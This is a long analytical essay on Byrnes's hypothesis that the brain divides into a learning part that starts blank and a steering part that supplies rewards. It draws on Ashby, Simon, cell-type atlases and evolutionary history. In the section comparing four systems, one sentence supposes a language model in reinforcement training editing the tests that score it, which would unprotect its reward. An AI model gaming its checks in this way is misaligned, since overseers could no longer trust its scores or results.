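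A reader of the next post in the series asked whether curiosity might come from the way the cortex and its neighbours are organised instead of from the steering part. Byrnes replied that signals from those structures certainly feed into the calculation of reward errors, and that some circuit must determine what effect they have. He wrote that when a connection between the two sides does something specific and important, it is "a little bit arbitrary" which side we assign it to. In the examples he had seen, it made more sense to count such connections with the brainstem and hypothalamus.

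This concession applies only to circuits on the border, not to the whole cortex, but it suggests that he sorts those circuits by what they do. That weakens the location claim, because if a hard-wired connection always goes to the steering part for being hard-wired, no connection on the border could count as an exception to it.

His clearest statement came in reply to the reader who had asked about connection strengths. The reader now wanted to know when a brain is "initialized", the programmer's word for setting a network's starting values, and jokingly suggested moments from the formation of the neural tube, the embryo's first nervous tissue, through birth to college graduation. The joke had a serious point, because connections in a growing brain form, strengthen and disappear while signals are already running through them, so there is no moment when the wiring stops and the learning starts.

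Byrnes answered with a test. If people someday write code that does the same useful things as the cortex, for exactly the same reason, might that code look like a from-scratch learner?

The test changes the question from one about tissue to one about procedure, since a program has a first step even if a growing brain does not. Byrnes went on to say that a cortex's ability to learn language must be explainable "in purely computational terms". In the explanation he sketches, one process searches through possibilities while another takes sentences apart, and he does not mention synapses. By "computational" he evidently means what Marr would have called algorithmic.

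The reader partly agreed, and thought a from-scratch program could conceivably reach nearly the same functional state as a brain. It would take a different and perhaps longer path because it would lack the shortcuts that evolution gave the brain, but the reader did not think those were strictly necessary. The reader still doubted that the real cortex starts from random connections, and cited evidence about wiring in animals that had never seen anything. The reader also remarked that Byrnes was arguing like a cognitive scientist, and that anyone who argues that way should propose an abstract system, show that it can do what a mind does and then match its components to parts of the brain. In the reader's view, Byrnes had skipped part of this.

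Because the test uses the word "might", a reader who says yes agrees only that such a program is possible. A from-scratch program could match an adult cortex that had started out pre-wired, just as the blank rat can reach the value that the pre-wired rat had from birth. The phrase "for exactly the same reason" would rule this out if it meant that the program and the cortex must have acquired their skills in the same way, but Byrnes seems to mean the principles that make the computation work. On that reading, a reader can say yes to the test and still reject the claim that human brains start with an empty cortex.

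Byrnes came closer to a claim about real brains when he added that the code would need no more data than the cortex does and would make the same kinds of mistakes in the same situations. The limit on data would distinguish the two rats, because the pre-wired rat needs fewer trials. A from-scratch program that learned as fast as a child, from the same experiences, would be much better evidence for his view of the brain than one that only reached the same adult ability. Nobody has written such a program, so for now his test clarifies his claim but gives no evidence for it.

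### How the list of structures has changed

Byrnes has revised his list of structures more than once. In *My computational framework for the brain* (2020), he called the two parts "Neocortex" and "Subcortex", though their contents did not match these anatomical names. He put the hippocampus in the neocortex part, along with parts of the thalamus, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia (which include the striatum and pallidum), because they help the neocortex do its calculations. He was already comparing the neocortex to a network with random weights, which can do nothing useful until it has learned. He first put the amygdala in the subcortex part, then moved it to the neocortex part after further research.

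In his 2022 series, Byrnes renamed the parts the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem and made learning from scratch the test for belonging to the learning part. At first he said that the whole telencephalon, the large front division of the brain, passed the test. He follows the anatomist Larry Swanson in dividing it into cortex, striatum and pallidum. In July 2024 he withdrew the claim for the pallidum, because he had come to regard parts of it as an extension of a brainstem system that controls arousal. He also removed the thalamus, because it does other things besides taking part in the cortex's learning and he did not want to overclaim. These changes reduced the learning part from 96% of the human brain's volume to "more than 90%". His changelog records no change to the definition of learning from scratch.

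The 2020 rule grouped at least part of the thalamus with the cortex, because the thalamus helps the cortex do its calculations. The later rule separates them, because the thalamus does not learn wholly from scratch. Byrnes classified them by the kind of algorithm, even though the two structures work closely together.

Byrnes left part of the pallidum undecided. He says that where it belongs depends on judgement calls about where the inputs and outputs of certain learning algorithms lie. If a learner's signals pass through a relay on their way to the muscles, the relay could count as the learner's last stage or as the first stage of the machinery that the learner controls. Byrnes also considers whether signals from one area of the cortex to another are inputs to a learner or part of its internal wiring. He prefers to count them as wiring, but says this is "just a way of talking". Experiments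 can therefore settle some parts of the boundary, such as whether a nucleus belongs to the arousal system, but other parts are a matter of convention.

Byrnes's list of brain regions has changed while his definition has stayed the same, as we should expect if he defines the split by algorithm and then looks for it in the brain. He still wants the list to be accurate, and he labelled the 2024 revision a "BIG CHANGE". The functional reading is right about what his terms mean, but the anatomical reading is right that he also makes a claim about tissue.

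### A dividing line that is "computational rather than phylogenetic"

The biologists Chen and Macosko (2026) have since adopted the split and stated its basis more directly. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, they call the most coherent dividing line "computational rather than phylogenetic". A phylogenetic line would follow evolutionary descent, as in the popular contrast between an old brain and a new one. They reject that contrast because both parts are ancient. The ancestor of all vertebrates already had a hypothalamus and a pallium, the structure that corresponds to the cortex. Even a fruit fly has a learning part, called the mushroom body.

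Chen and Macosko use "computational" here in contrast to evolutionary history, not to algorithms or hardware, so the word doesn't refer to Marr's first level. Elsewhere they call the split an "algorithmic division", and they describe the two parts mostly by their procedures. The learning part runs algorithms that store, consult and update models of the world, while the steering part deals with special cases one at a time, as tax software does.

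Swallowing is one example. A circuit in the lower brainstem has to activate dozens of head muscles in the right order while taking account of breathing and of what is already in the mouth and stomach. Evolution had to provide for each condition separately, whereas the cortex finds general patterns in its input, such as faces or the sounds of speech.

They also make claims at Marr's other two levels. They say the steering part "provides the goal" and compare it to the rule that gives the chess program AlphaZero +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is a claim about what the steering part is for, so it belongs at the computational level. Their evidence is implementational, because it comes from counting the types of nerve cell in different regions. They say they ground the distinction in "algorithmic function and scaling principles", which combines an algorithmic criterion with a pattern in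 the tissue that they think the criterion explains.

Their list of structures resembles Byrnes's, but they assign the whole pallidum to the steering part, while Byrnes assigns only portions of it. They also speak of a learning part in the fruit fly, which has no cortex, so for them the term cannot simply name a set of vertebrate structures.

They do not commit themselves to one of Byrnes's important claims, that the cortex starts out useless. In their account the learning part learns within a lifetime, and inputs and training "mostly" determine what the cortex comes to contain. A cortex that evolution had partly trained in advance could also fit that description, so someone could accept their dividing line and still reject Byrnes's claim. Their agreement with Byrnes about the rest is not independent support for him, because they credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and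 thank him for help with the writing.

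## Does the claim still say anything once location is dropped?

If the claim is about brain tissue, one useful inborn circuit in the cortex would contradict it. But if Byrnes's terms refer to kinds of procedure, as most of his remarks suggest, a defender can answer such a finding by saying that the claim was never about tissue. A sceptic can then reply that the remaining claim is true of everything.

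### The worry that every system has a learner and a steerer

The sceptic starts from the fact that anything that changes must change in some way. For example, the value of the light goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, while the rule "correct half the error" stays the same.

The instruction could change too. An animal might correct half of the error on the first trial, a third on the second and a quarter on the third. But the fraction follows its own rule, 1/(n + 1) on trial n. Whenever a rule changes, we can combine it with the rule for changing it, and the combined rule stays fixed.

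W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer in the study of control in machines and animals, asked in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) whether a machine could follow strict laws and still reorganise itself, which many people denied. By 1962 he had concluded that, strictly speaking, no machine can reorganise itself. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, summarises the argument. Ashby defined a system's organisation as the rule that determines its future state from its present state. If the rule seems to depend on the present state, that dependence is part of a larger rule, which does not change. Ashby wrote that a machine can look self-organising only when it is coupled to another machine.

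Every changing system contains something fixed and something that changes. The sceptic finally calls the changing thing a learner and the fixed thing a steerer. By these definitions a brain has both, but so does a river, because its water moves while gravity stays constant.

This last step misdescribes Byrnes, who doesn't divide the brain into fixed and changing parts. He puts the cortex's learning rules in the learning part, though they are fixed, and the mouse's tally of fights in the steering part, though it changes. Marblestone, in Asterisk, also describes the steering part as only relatively static. And Ashby's second machine only has to alter the first one, not judge whether the result is any good.

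The objection succeeds against looser versions of the hypothesis, such as "part of the brain learns and part of it guides the learning". To be more informative than these, the functional reading must include conditions that some possible systems don't meet.

### Conditions that give the claim content

The first condition is a *blank start*, which means learning from scratch by adjusting many quantities. This would be false if the learner did better than chance before any experience, or if it had only a few quantities to adjust. The condition is an idealisation, so a small departure should not make it false. McClamrock compares two adding machines that make mistakes when the numbers are too large. If the mistakes begin only with enormous numbers, it is still reasonable to call the machine an adder, but not if they begin above 7. He doubts that there is a general answer to how closely a system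 must match the idealisation.

The fixed rules must also provide a *built-in standard*, which in Byrnes's hypothesis is the reward function. Every learner has fixed rules, but they might only determine how quickly it changes. This condition would fail if animals had to learn from experience that pain is bad, with nothing inborn to guide that learning.

The standard must also be *protected*, meaning that the learner cannot change it at will. If a rat could record a reward of 1 on every trial, with or without juice, it would stop learning about juice. An animal that could make hunger pleasant just by deciding to would not meet this condition. The standard can still change with age or experience.

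Reinforcement learning already has a rule for drawing this kind of boundary. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, an animal's muscles and rewards belong to its environment, even though its own body computes the rewards. The rule concerns only what the agent controls, so the agent may know a good deal about how its rewards arise. The boundary does not depend on the skull or any region inside it.

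Next, the fixed rules must contain *no pointers* to the concepts that the learner will form. The steering part can react to salt on the tongue, but Byrnes assumes that it has no access to concepts such as soy sauce or debt unless someone can explain how it would get that access. The condition would be false if the genes could pick out, in every member of a species, the cells that will come to represent a given learned concept.

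Finally, the interface between the learner and the fixed rules must be *narrow*, meaning that few signals cross it compared with the signals inside each part. This condition would fail if the two were so entangled that any other way of dividing the system would separate it just as cleanly. The condition is vague until somebody says how to measure it.

### Near-decomposability

In 1962, Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found artificial intelligence, called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups.

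His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Using invented numbers, suppose there are two rooms, one with cubicles at 30 and 20 degrees and the other with cubicles at 18 and 8. Suppose also that the difference between cubicles in the same room halves every hour, while the difference between the rooms' averages shrinks by 1% an hour.

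After five hours, the cubicles in each room differ by about 0.3 degrees, but the rooms still differ by 11.4 degrees. After ten days, the rooms differ by about 1 degree. Each room therefore settles almost independently of the other in the short run. In the long run the rooms affect each other, but only through their averages, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the temperature of the whole building.

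To apply this to any system, we list its quantities and record how strongly each one affects every other over a short time. This gives a square grid of numbers. The system is nearly decomposable if we can order the list so that all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal. We can choose any order, so quantities in the same block need not be physically close together.

Simon thought that very few imaginable systems have this property, but that it is common in nature. How few depends on how small the numbers outside the blocks have to be. Anyone who claims that the brain has a narrow interface should choose that threshold before looking at the data.

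He also gave a reason to expect the property in living things. If a watch of 1,000 parts falls to pieces whenever its maker is interrupted, and the chance of interruption is 1% at each part, the maker will take thousands of times as long as a rival who first builds stable groups of ten. Evolution should therefore favour organisms made of stable sub-units. This is a reason to expect many divisions in a brain, but not Byrnes's in particular. A narrow interface can separate seeing from hearing as easily as learning from steering, so the condition identifies Byrnes's split only in combination with the others.

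Reward fits part of Simon's account. It is an aggregate, like the average temperature of a room, because it reduces much of the activity in the steering part to a rough measure of good or bad. But rewards are not weak influences. Byrnes thinks differences in reward explain why one animal buries nuts and another seeks approval. Simon met a similar problem in economics, where consumers are strongly linked to most industries, and he loosened his definition to allow for it. The steering part needs the same exception, because some of its signals reach much of the learner.

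A later criticism is harder to accommodate. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that Simon's 1962 account did not consider non-linearity, which allows small initial differences to grow into large differences in outcome. This makes it doubtful that we can separate the influences of connected subsystems. Learners may well behave this way, since a slightly different reward early in life could lead an animal to different experiences, and these to different habits. We should therefore take the narrow interface as a claim about how much information passes between the two parts and how independent they are in the short run. It does not imply that anyone could predict what a learner will become from a summary of its rewards.

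### Four systems to test

The conditions are useful only if they separate some systems from others. The table applies them to four systems and lists the language model twice because its situation changes after training.

| System | Blank start | Built-in standard | Protected standard | No pointers | Narrow interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes | No concepts to point to | No |
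| Maze program with a table of values | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Barely |
| Network with evolved starting weights | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Language model in reinforcement training | Only if its life began at pretraining | Yes | Usually | Partly | Yes |
| Language model in use | No | None | None | None | None |

A thermostat comes close to following the correction rule. It subtracts the room's temperature from the setting on its dial and turns on the heating if the error is positive. The dial setting serves as a standard of good and bad that the thermostat cannot change. But nothing in the device changes lastingly, so it works no better after a year than on the day it was installed. The supposed learner is also a single switch, with no signals passing between parts inside it. The hypothesis implies that brains are not like this.

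A small reward-learning program is a better match. Suppose it has to find its way out of a maze of 100 squares. It keeps a value for each of the four moves on each square, so it has 400 values, all starting at 0. The reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. After each move, the program adds the reward to nine-tenths of the best value on the next square, then shifts the move's value halfway towards that sum. The nine-tenths factor makes short routes worth more than long ones.

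On its first run the program moves at random, and only the final move gains a value (0.5). If the second run takes the same route, the value of the second-to-last move rises to 0.225. Over repeated runs, useful values spread backwards from the exit in this way.

The 400 values and the rule that computes the reward sit in one memory, and the operating system may put them at different addresses each time the program runs, so the steering part has no fixed location. The program still starts blank and has a built-in standard that it cannot change. If a bug let one of its moves overwrite the reward for the exit, the standard would no longer be protected, even though the values and the rule were still at the same addresses.

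The table of values does break one condition. The programmer laid it out and knows which entry stands for moving left on square 37, so the reward rule could refer to that entry before the program has learned anything. The interface is also not very narrow, since the program reads four values and changes one for each reward that crosses it.

Both problems shrink if we replace the table with a neural network that has a million random weights and takes a picture of the maze as input. Nobody can then say in advance which part of the network will come to respond to dead ends, and the traffic inside the learner far exceeds the single number coming in. The reward rule is still too simple to have much traffic of its own. This version meets the conditions about as well as a program with a one-line reward can, and its two parts have no fixed locations, so the split can be meaningful without being tied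 to anatomy.

The most important test is a network whose starting weights evolved, because it resembles the idea that evolution pretrained the cortex, which is the main rival to Byrnes's view. We could make many copies of the maze network with slightly different starting weights and let each copy learn for a short time. We would then keep the starting weights of the copies that escape fastest, vary them, and repeat for thousands of generations. Eventually, a new copy might head for the exit on its first attempt.

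The reward rule is unchanged and still separate from the network, so this system fits a definition of the split as "a learner trained by a fixed reward". The requirement that the learner start blank excludes it. The condition that there are no pointers may fail too, because if evolution always gives a certain unit the job of signalling a dead end, and learning doesn't change that unit, evolution can also connect the reward rule to it. This network is easy to build, and it lacks something that Byrnes believes brains have, so the functional reading is not trivial.

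A current language model is harder to classify. Engineers first train it from random weights to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Then they train it by reinforcement, in which the model produces answers and software scores them, for example by checking the result of a calculation or by using a second model trained on people's preferences.

Whether a language model starts blank depends on when its lifetime begins. It is blank at the start of pretraining but can already write essays when reinforcement learning begins, so anyone applying the condition has to define the lifetime first. Pretraining, which is text prediction, also has no standard of good and bad in Byrnes's sense, because a correctly predicted lie scores as well as a correctly predicted truth.

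During reinforcement, the software supplies a standard that the model normally cannot change. The standard would lose this protection if, for example, the software scored a program by running tests that the model could edit. Pointers to learned concepts are a mixed case. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) write in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the structures such models learn are not obviously localised anywhere in the network, so the software cannot simply point to the model's concept of politeness. But a second language model can judge whether an answer is polite. The standard can therefore use a concept that another model has learned, which the hypothalamus has no obvious way of doing.

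Once a language model is in use, nothing computes a reward, so it is a trained learner with no steering part. The brain that Byrnes describes is different, since its steering part goes on sending rewards throughout life. The language model's past training to predict text still affects its behaviour, although nothing scores its predictions any longer. Ku and colleagues give an example from GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. It also decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

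### When giving up the tissue is legitimate

Defining something by its function instead of its location can make a claim more accurate. McClamrock notes that the same air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. If a mechanic who has always identified chokes by their brass colour came across a steel one, it would be more accurate to define a choke by what it does to the air. Other people could still show that the mechanic had misidentified a valve.

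Suppose the mechanic claims that chokes never stick. Shown one that has stuck, the mechanic replies that a stuck valve is not really a choke. This also defines a choke by its function, but it makes the claim impossible to refute.

Moving from the anatomical to the functional reading is legitimate if the claim still rules out something it ruled out before the move. Ruling out something new is not enough. Suppose researchers found inborn skills all over the cortex, and a defender answered that the split had really been about the cortex learning faster than the brainstem. That could be true, and experiments could test it, but it would be a new claim, and evidence for the old one would not support it.

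The functional reading, with its conditions, is legitimate by this rule. A cortex like the evolved network was incompatible with Byrnes's hypothesis when the hypothesis was about tissue, and it remains incompatible under the functional reading. His test about code that does the cortex's job passes only with the limit on data that he added later.

Reclassifying individual circuits needs more care. If someone finds an inborn face detector in the cortex, a defender can assign it to the steering part, and doing this once does the claim little harm. But doing it every time would make it true by definition that the learning part starts blank. To prevent this, the defender needs a way to recognise a learner that doesn't depend on how it starts. One candidate is Byrnes's question of whether a bigger version would work better after training. A patch of cortex that passed this test but also had useful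 inborn wiring would count against his claim, because he could not reassign it to the steering part.

The rule is lenient, because a claim can still rule something out after it has stopped ruling out what a particular argument needs it to, so the rule has to apply to each argument separately. The argument that a programmer cannot point to the concept of curing Alzheimer's disease relies on the absence of pointers, and would hold even if every anatomical detail were wrong. Byrnes's inference that the brainstem and hypothalamus must be responsible for a newborn's unlearned skills relies on location, so anyone who has answered an objection by saying that the split is not about places can no longer use it.

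## What can facts about brain tissue show about algorithms?

If we define the learning and steering parts by the procedures they run, we still have to find out which procedures real brains run. Much of the evidence is about tissue, such as how many cells a region has, what kinds they are, how they connect and when they evolved. Some of these facts can help show which algorithms are possible or likely, though they don't describe the algorithms themselves.

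### How evidence passes between levels

Facts about brain tissue can rule out an algorithm. For example, a circuit with one adjustable connection cannot store a thousand unrelated facts. Another example is backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks. It sends the output error backwards through the network to work out how much each weight, or connection strength, contributed to it, using the same weights in both directions. Most connections between nerve cells carry signals one way, so a brain would need a second set whose strengths somehow matched those of the first. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes reports that most researchers think nerve cells cannot run exact backpropagation. A reader replied that some recent proposals for a biologically realistic version were beginning to make sense. So the tissue rules out the exact algorithm but not similar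 ones.

A fact about brain tissue usually only makes it more or less probable that the brain uses a given algorithm. The size of the change depends on how likely that fact would be under each rival hypothesis. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a region contains a learner with many adjustable quantities, and then finds that the region consists of millions of near-identical cells. If 80% of regions with such a learner would look like this and only 20% of other regions would, her confidence should rise to 80%, but it should stay at 50% if 80% of both kinds would.

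Different structures can also do the same job. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* describes artificial networks of 100 units that learned to switch between rhythms when they received a brief pulse. Training produced three different mechanisms for switching, so two real rhythm-making circuits may differ and still do the same job.

Conversely, a regular structure may have a cause that has little to do with any particular algorithm. Larger brains have more folds and more white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, and both follow regular trends across species. *Scaling laws in the mammalian neocortex* (2002) explains these trends in terms of processing speed and energy use.

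### Counting types of cell

In 2023 several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain. They separated the tissue into single cells or cell nuclei, measured which genes were active in each, and grouped those with similar activity into types. They found thousands of types and mapped where they occur in the brain.

Chen and Macosko compare the number of neurons in each brain region with the number of neuron types. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the same few types recur throughout them, with modest local variations. The hippocampus and striatum are similar. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, most of the small clusters of cells have highly distinct types of their own. This overturned an earlier estimate by Richard Masland, who studied the retina, that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types.

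Chen and Macosko describe the difference with two power laws, in which the number of types grows as the number of neurons raised to some exponent. In their text, they put the exponent below 1 for the learning part and above 1 for the steering part, but give no values. With invented exponents of 0.2 for the learning part and 1.2 for the steering part, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types in the first case and about 16 times as many in the second.

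One proposed explanation is that a learning system grows by adding copies of the same parts, whereas each new instinct needs new parts. This would also explain how our ancestors' cortex could double in size relative to the chimpanzee's in only six million years, since that needed more cells but no new design. The midbrain, although ancient, has kept evolving new cell types.

The cell-type counts come from published atlases, but the interpretation is newer and less secure. Chen and Macosko posted their preprint in February 2026, and it does not seem to have been published in a journal since. They took the division into a learning part and a steering part from Byrnes and fitted it to data they already had. A stricter test would sort the regions by their cell types alone and check whether the same two groups appeared. The thalamus would probably be grouped with the hypothalamus and brainstem,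 because it also has many cell types, yet neither Byrnes nor Chen and Macosko list it in the steering part.

A tissue can have many cell types for reasons other than instincts and rewards. The retina has dozens, arranged in precise, repeated circuits, and some respond to one particular thing, such as upward motion. But the retina passes on what the eye sees without scoring it, so it is not a reward function. Having many cell types therefore suggests that evolution specified a circuit in detail, which is evidence that the circuit does not start out blank, but it does not show that the circuit provides a standard of good and bad.

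Chen and Macosko have evidence from stimulation experiments that supports the word "steering" more directly than any count of cell types. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells that they assign to the steering part can produce thirst, itch or nausea. In people, stimulating the hypothalamus or midbrain has produced despair and shame.

Size may matter as well, because a very small nervous system has no room for many neurons of the same type. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and *An entropic measure of diverse specialization highlights multifunctional neurons in annotated connectomes* counts 118 types based on gene activity, or fewer than three neurons per type.

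Development is another possible cause of the variety in cell types. According to *A high-resolution atlas of the brain predicts lineage and birth order*, much of the variety in the fly's central brain follows from which family of cells a neuron was born into and when. Many types could therefore result from a complicated way of growing rather than a complicated job. This explains how the types arise but not why evolution kept them, so it competes only partly with Chen and Macosko's account.

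Counts of cell types need careful interpretation. In the mouse atlas from *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*, white matter contained 61% as much cell-type diversity as the whole cerebral cortex, although it consists mostly of nerve fibres and nobody thinks it runs 61% as many procedures.

Despite these points, the overall pattern is still evidence that evolution built the two groups of regions in different ways. But it is very little evidence about whether the learner starts blank, which is Byrnes's most disputed claim. The maze network with evolved starting weights, which headed for the exit on its first attempt, and the same network with random starting weights could both have a million units of one type, so counting types would not distinguish them. Marblestone, in Asterisk, takes the 2023 counts as support for Byrnes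 because a learner needs only a generic, somewhat random scaffold and a learning algorithm. The counts are consistent with a generic scaffold, but they do not show that it is random.

### One algorithm for the whole cortex?

Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. One reason to believe it is that the same cell types recur across the cortex. Another is that the cortex changes gradually from place to place. Some areas have three layers of cells and most have six, with nearly continuous gradations in between. Byrnes argues that two unrelated algorithms would not blend like this. For example, no series of useful programs leads step by step from one that sorts lists to one that solves logic puzzles. But an engineer can shrink certain parts of a neural network little by little until they disappear, and the network can still learn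 at every stage.

Hardly anyone believes in complete uniformity. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that only Jeff Hawkins did. Byrnes replied by quoting Hawkins, who says that the issue is how much the regions share, and that Vernon Mountcastle, the neuroscientist who proposed the common algorithm, knew there were variations.

The cortex varies considerably from area to area. One map of the human cortex distinguishes 180 areas, and the reader pointed out that areas also differ in how they develop. *Spatial omics in the AI era* reports that in macaque monkeys the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons shifts steadily from the sensory areas to those that combine information from several senses, and that primates have types of neuron in the fourth layer that other animals lack.

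Byrnes treats most such differences between areas as different settings of one learning algorithm, such as how fast an area learns or how its parts connect. This reply is too easy if any difference can count as a setting. His more useful criterion is that someone who fully understood one area would be well on the way to understanding all the others. Researchers could check this only after fully understanding one area.

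Byrnes argues from the uniformity of the cortex that it learns from scratch. The adult cortex handles sight, sound, movement, language and planning. If one algorithm does all of this, something else must explain why these abilities differ, and learning is an obvious candidate. Similarly, the transformer, a single design of neural network, can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending on its training. Byrnes cannot see how a uniform cortex could do so many things if it had not learned them.

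However, a uniform cortex might not be blank. It could use one procedure everywhere while evolution gave each area its own starting connection strengths, just as identical flash drives can leave the factory with different files on them. To rule this out, Byrnes needs the further premise that genes cannot supply that much content.

Uniform tissue may also have a simpler explanation. In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (2019), the neuroscientist Paul Cisek describes how fibres from the thalamus reach the cortex. In mammals they enter at right angles to the surface and form columns, which evolution could multiply without much extra wiring. In birds and reptiles the fibres run along the corresponding structure instead. Copying these columns would make the cortex look uniform whether or not it started blank. Cisek also thinks that the columns inherited different jobs,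 because each part of the cortex kept its ancestral connections. On his account, separate circuits handle reaching, grasping and looking, and each represents space in the way its actions require.

The evidence for the rest of the learning part is thinner. The same kind of spiny neuron seems to occur throughout the striatum, but Byrnes thinks he may have been the first to write the phrase "striatal uniformity". There is a literature on a "universal cerebellar transform" in the cerebellum, but no consensus. Byrnes believes in uniformity in all three places, but his definition of learning from scratch does not require it. If he were wrong about uniformity, his hypothesis would have less support but could still be true.

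### A trillion choices and a small genome

Arithmetic partly supports the missing premise, that genes cannot supply the content. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so specifying it takes two bits, or yes-or-no choices. The whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte.

Granule cells are tiny neurons, and an adult's cerebellum contains about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Suppose, for illustration, that each one receives four inputs and that each input comes from one of 32 neighbouring fibres. Specifying one fibre out of 32 takes five bits, so specifying the inputs takes 20 bits for each cell and a trillion bits for all of them, more than 160 times what the genome holds.

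If a cell's four inputs must come from different fibres and their order doesn't matter, there are 35,960 possible combinations, so the requirement falls to about 15 bits per cell, or 760 billion bits in all. The exact figures matter little, because even a single yes-or-no choice per granule cell would take 50 billion bits. That is eight times as many as the genome can hold, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

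So the genome cannot specify each connection separately. The connections could still be orderly, because a short rule can determine a huge number of them. For example, the rule "connect each cell to the four nearest fibres" settles all 200 billion connections. Similarly, a short computer program can print a trillion digits of pi, and although the digits look random, the program determines every one.

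Other evidence is needed to tell whether connections follow a rule or form by chance. In the fruit fly's mushroom body, the neurons that play the same role as granule cells are connected differently in genetically identical flies, so genes do not fix every connection there. Byrnes knows of no equally direct evidence for vertebrates.

He does have a reason to expect the connections to be random. Granule cells seem to carry out pattern separation, which means turning similar inputs into less similar outputs. Suppose 16 of the 32 fibres are active when a rat smells cheese and 16 when it smells butter, with 12 active for both, so three-quarters of the cheese fibres are also butter fibres. If each granule cell connects to four fibres at random and fires only when all four are active, about 5% of granule cells will fire for cheese, and only 27% of those will also fire for butter.

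A later cell can now learn to tell the smells apart by adjusting its connections from the granule cells. The random stage doesn't need to learn. Byrnes suggests that this arrangement evolved because nerve cells can easily train one layer of connections, while sending errors back through several layers is hard for them, perhaps impossible.

If it is random which granule cells fire for cheese, the genes cannot connect those cells to anything useful in advance, so whatever uses their signals must learn how. Byrnes argues that evolution could not get around this even if a head start would help the animal. His argument about the mouse's escape circuit is similar, but it assumed that the visual cortex starts blank, while here random wiring gives a reason for the blank start.

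The conclusion is still a little too strong. A cell that added up the activity of thousands of granule cells connected to the same bundle of fibres would signal roughly how active the bundle was, even without learning, because chance differences in the wiring would average out. Random wiring prevents only the inborn use of finer distinctions, such as cheese versus butter.

Byrnes extends the argument to the cortex, where many areas have granule cells in the fourth layer, their main input layer. The reader who objected to uniformity accepted the argument for the cerebellum and the fly's mushroom body but not for the cortex, because sensory areas contain orderly maps in which neighbouring fourth-layer cells respond to similar things. If 32 neighbours carry nearly the same signal, it hardly matters which of them a cell in the next layer connects to, and evolution could build on the map. The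 reader also said that connections from the fourth layer are not random.

The argument from genome size is also weak evidence against small inborn circuits. An inborn face detector with 10,000 connections, at 15 bits each, would take up 150,000 bits, or one forty-thousandth of the genome. The genome is almost certainly too small to specify every connection in the cortex individually, but it could specify a few pre-wired patches and a compact rule that gives the entire cortex a useful start.

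### Old brains and new brains

Some well-known objections to the split are about history or anatomy rather than algorithms. One is that it revives the triune brain, a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan made famous in the 1960s and 1970s. They divided the brain into a "reptilian" core, a limbic system wrapped around it and a neocortex on the outside, and held that these evolved in that order. Byrnes calls the theory rubbish but admits that his own theory looks like it.

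The two divisions do not coincide:

| Structure | Layer in the triune brain | Part in Byrnes's division |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | Reptilian | Steering |
| Striatum | Reptilian | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic | Steering |
| Hippocampus | Limbic | Learning |
| Neocortex | Neocortex | Learning |

The triune theory's history is also wrong. The lamprey is a jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 520 million years ago. According to Cisek, it has the circuits of the basal ganglia in every detail studied so far. Its pallium, the counterpart of our cortex, contains a map of the visual field and an area that produces movements when stimulated. Vertebrates therefore did not start with a reptilian core and add the other layers later. This refutes the claim that the steering part is old and the learning part new, a claim that Byrnes, Chen and Macosko also reject. It does not affect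 the claim that a learner starts blank and is scored by fixed rules, which doesn't depend on when either part evolved.

A critic could use Cisek's history to argue that the learning part is not a natural unit. In his account, the front division of the brain, including the cortex and striatum, grew out of the region that became the hypothalamus, while the cerebellum developed separately from the hindbrain between 500 and 450 million years ago. The cortex is therefore closer in evolutionary descent to the hypothalamus than to the cerebellum, but Byrnes groups the cortex and cerebellum together in the learning part.

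Structures that evolved separately can run similar algorithms, just as birds and bats both fly. Chen and Macosko accept that the learning structures are evolutionarily distinct and say that what they share is being built from repeated units. So this objection doesn't refute the algorithmic claim either, but it does weaken one argument for the location claim. If the cortex and cerebellum were closely related, one might infer that the cerebellum learns from scratch because the cortex does. Since they aren't, the claim needs separate evidence for each structure.

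Cisek also argues that evolution, unlike an engineer designing a solution to a problem, only modifies what is already growing, so a sensible division of the problem need not match any division in the brain. This is a good reason not to infer that the brain has two parts from the fact that animals need both skills and a standard. Cisek replaces the usual psychological categories with nested feedback loops, in which each action tends to remove the condition that prompted it, as eating removes hunger. That is a claim about procedure, and it could conflict with Byrnes's account. But the order in which structures evolved cannot settle such a conflict, because a structure's present procedure may differ from its ancestor's. For example, dopamine may originally have switched animals between feeding where they were and searching further away, and only later have come to signal reward.

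### Where single structures belong

Disputes about single structures are easier to assess. Byrnes counts one part of the amygdala as cortex and another as striatum, and anatomists disagree about where a neighbouring group of cells, the extended amygdala, belongs. Since he thinks both cortex and striatum learn from scratch, moving a piece from one to the other would not affect even his claim about where this learning happens. A piece of the amygdala that produced useful fear reactions without any learning would be an exception to that claim. It would count against the idea of a blank start only if it also behaved like a learner that improves with size.

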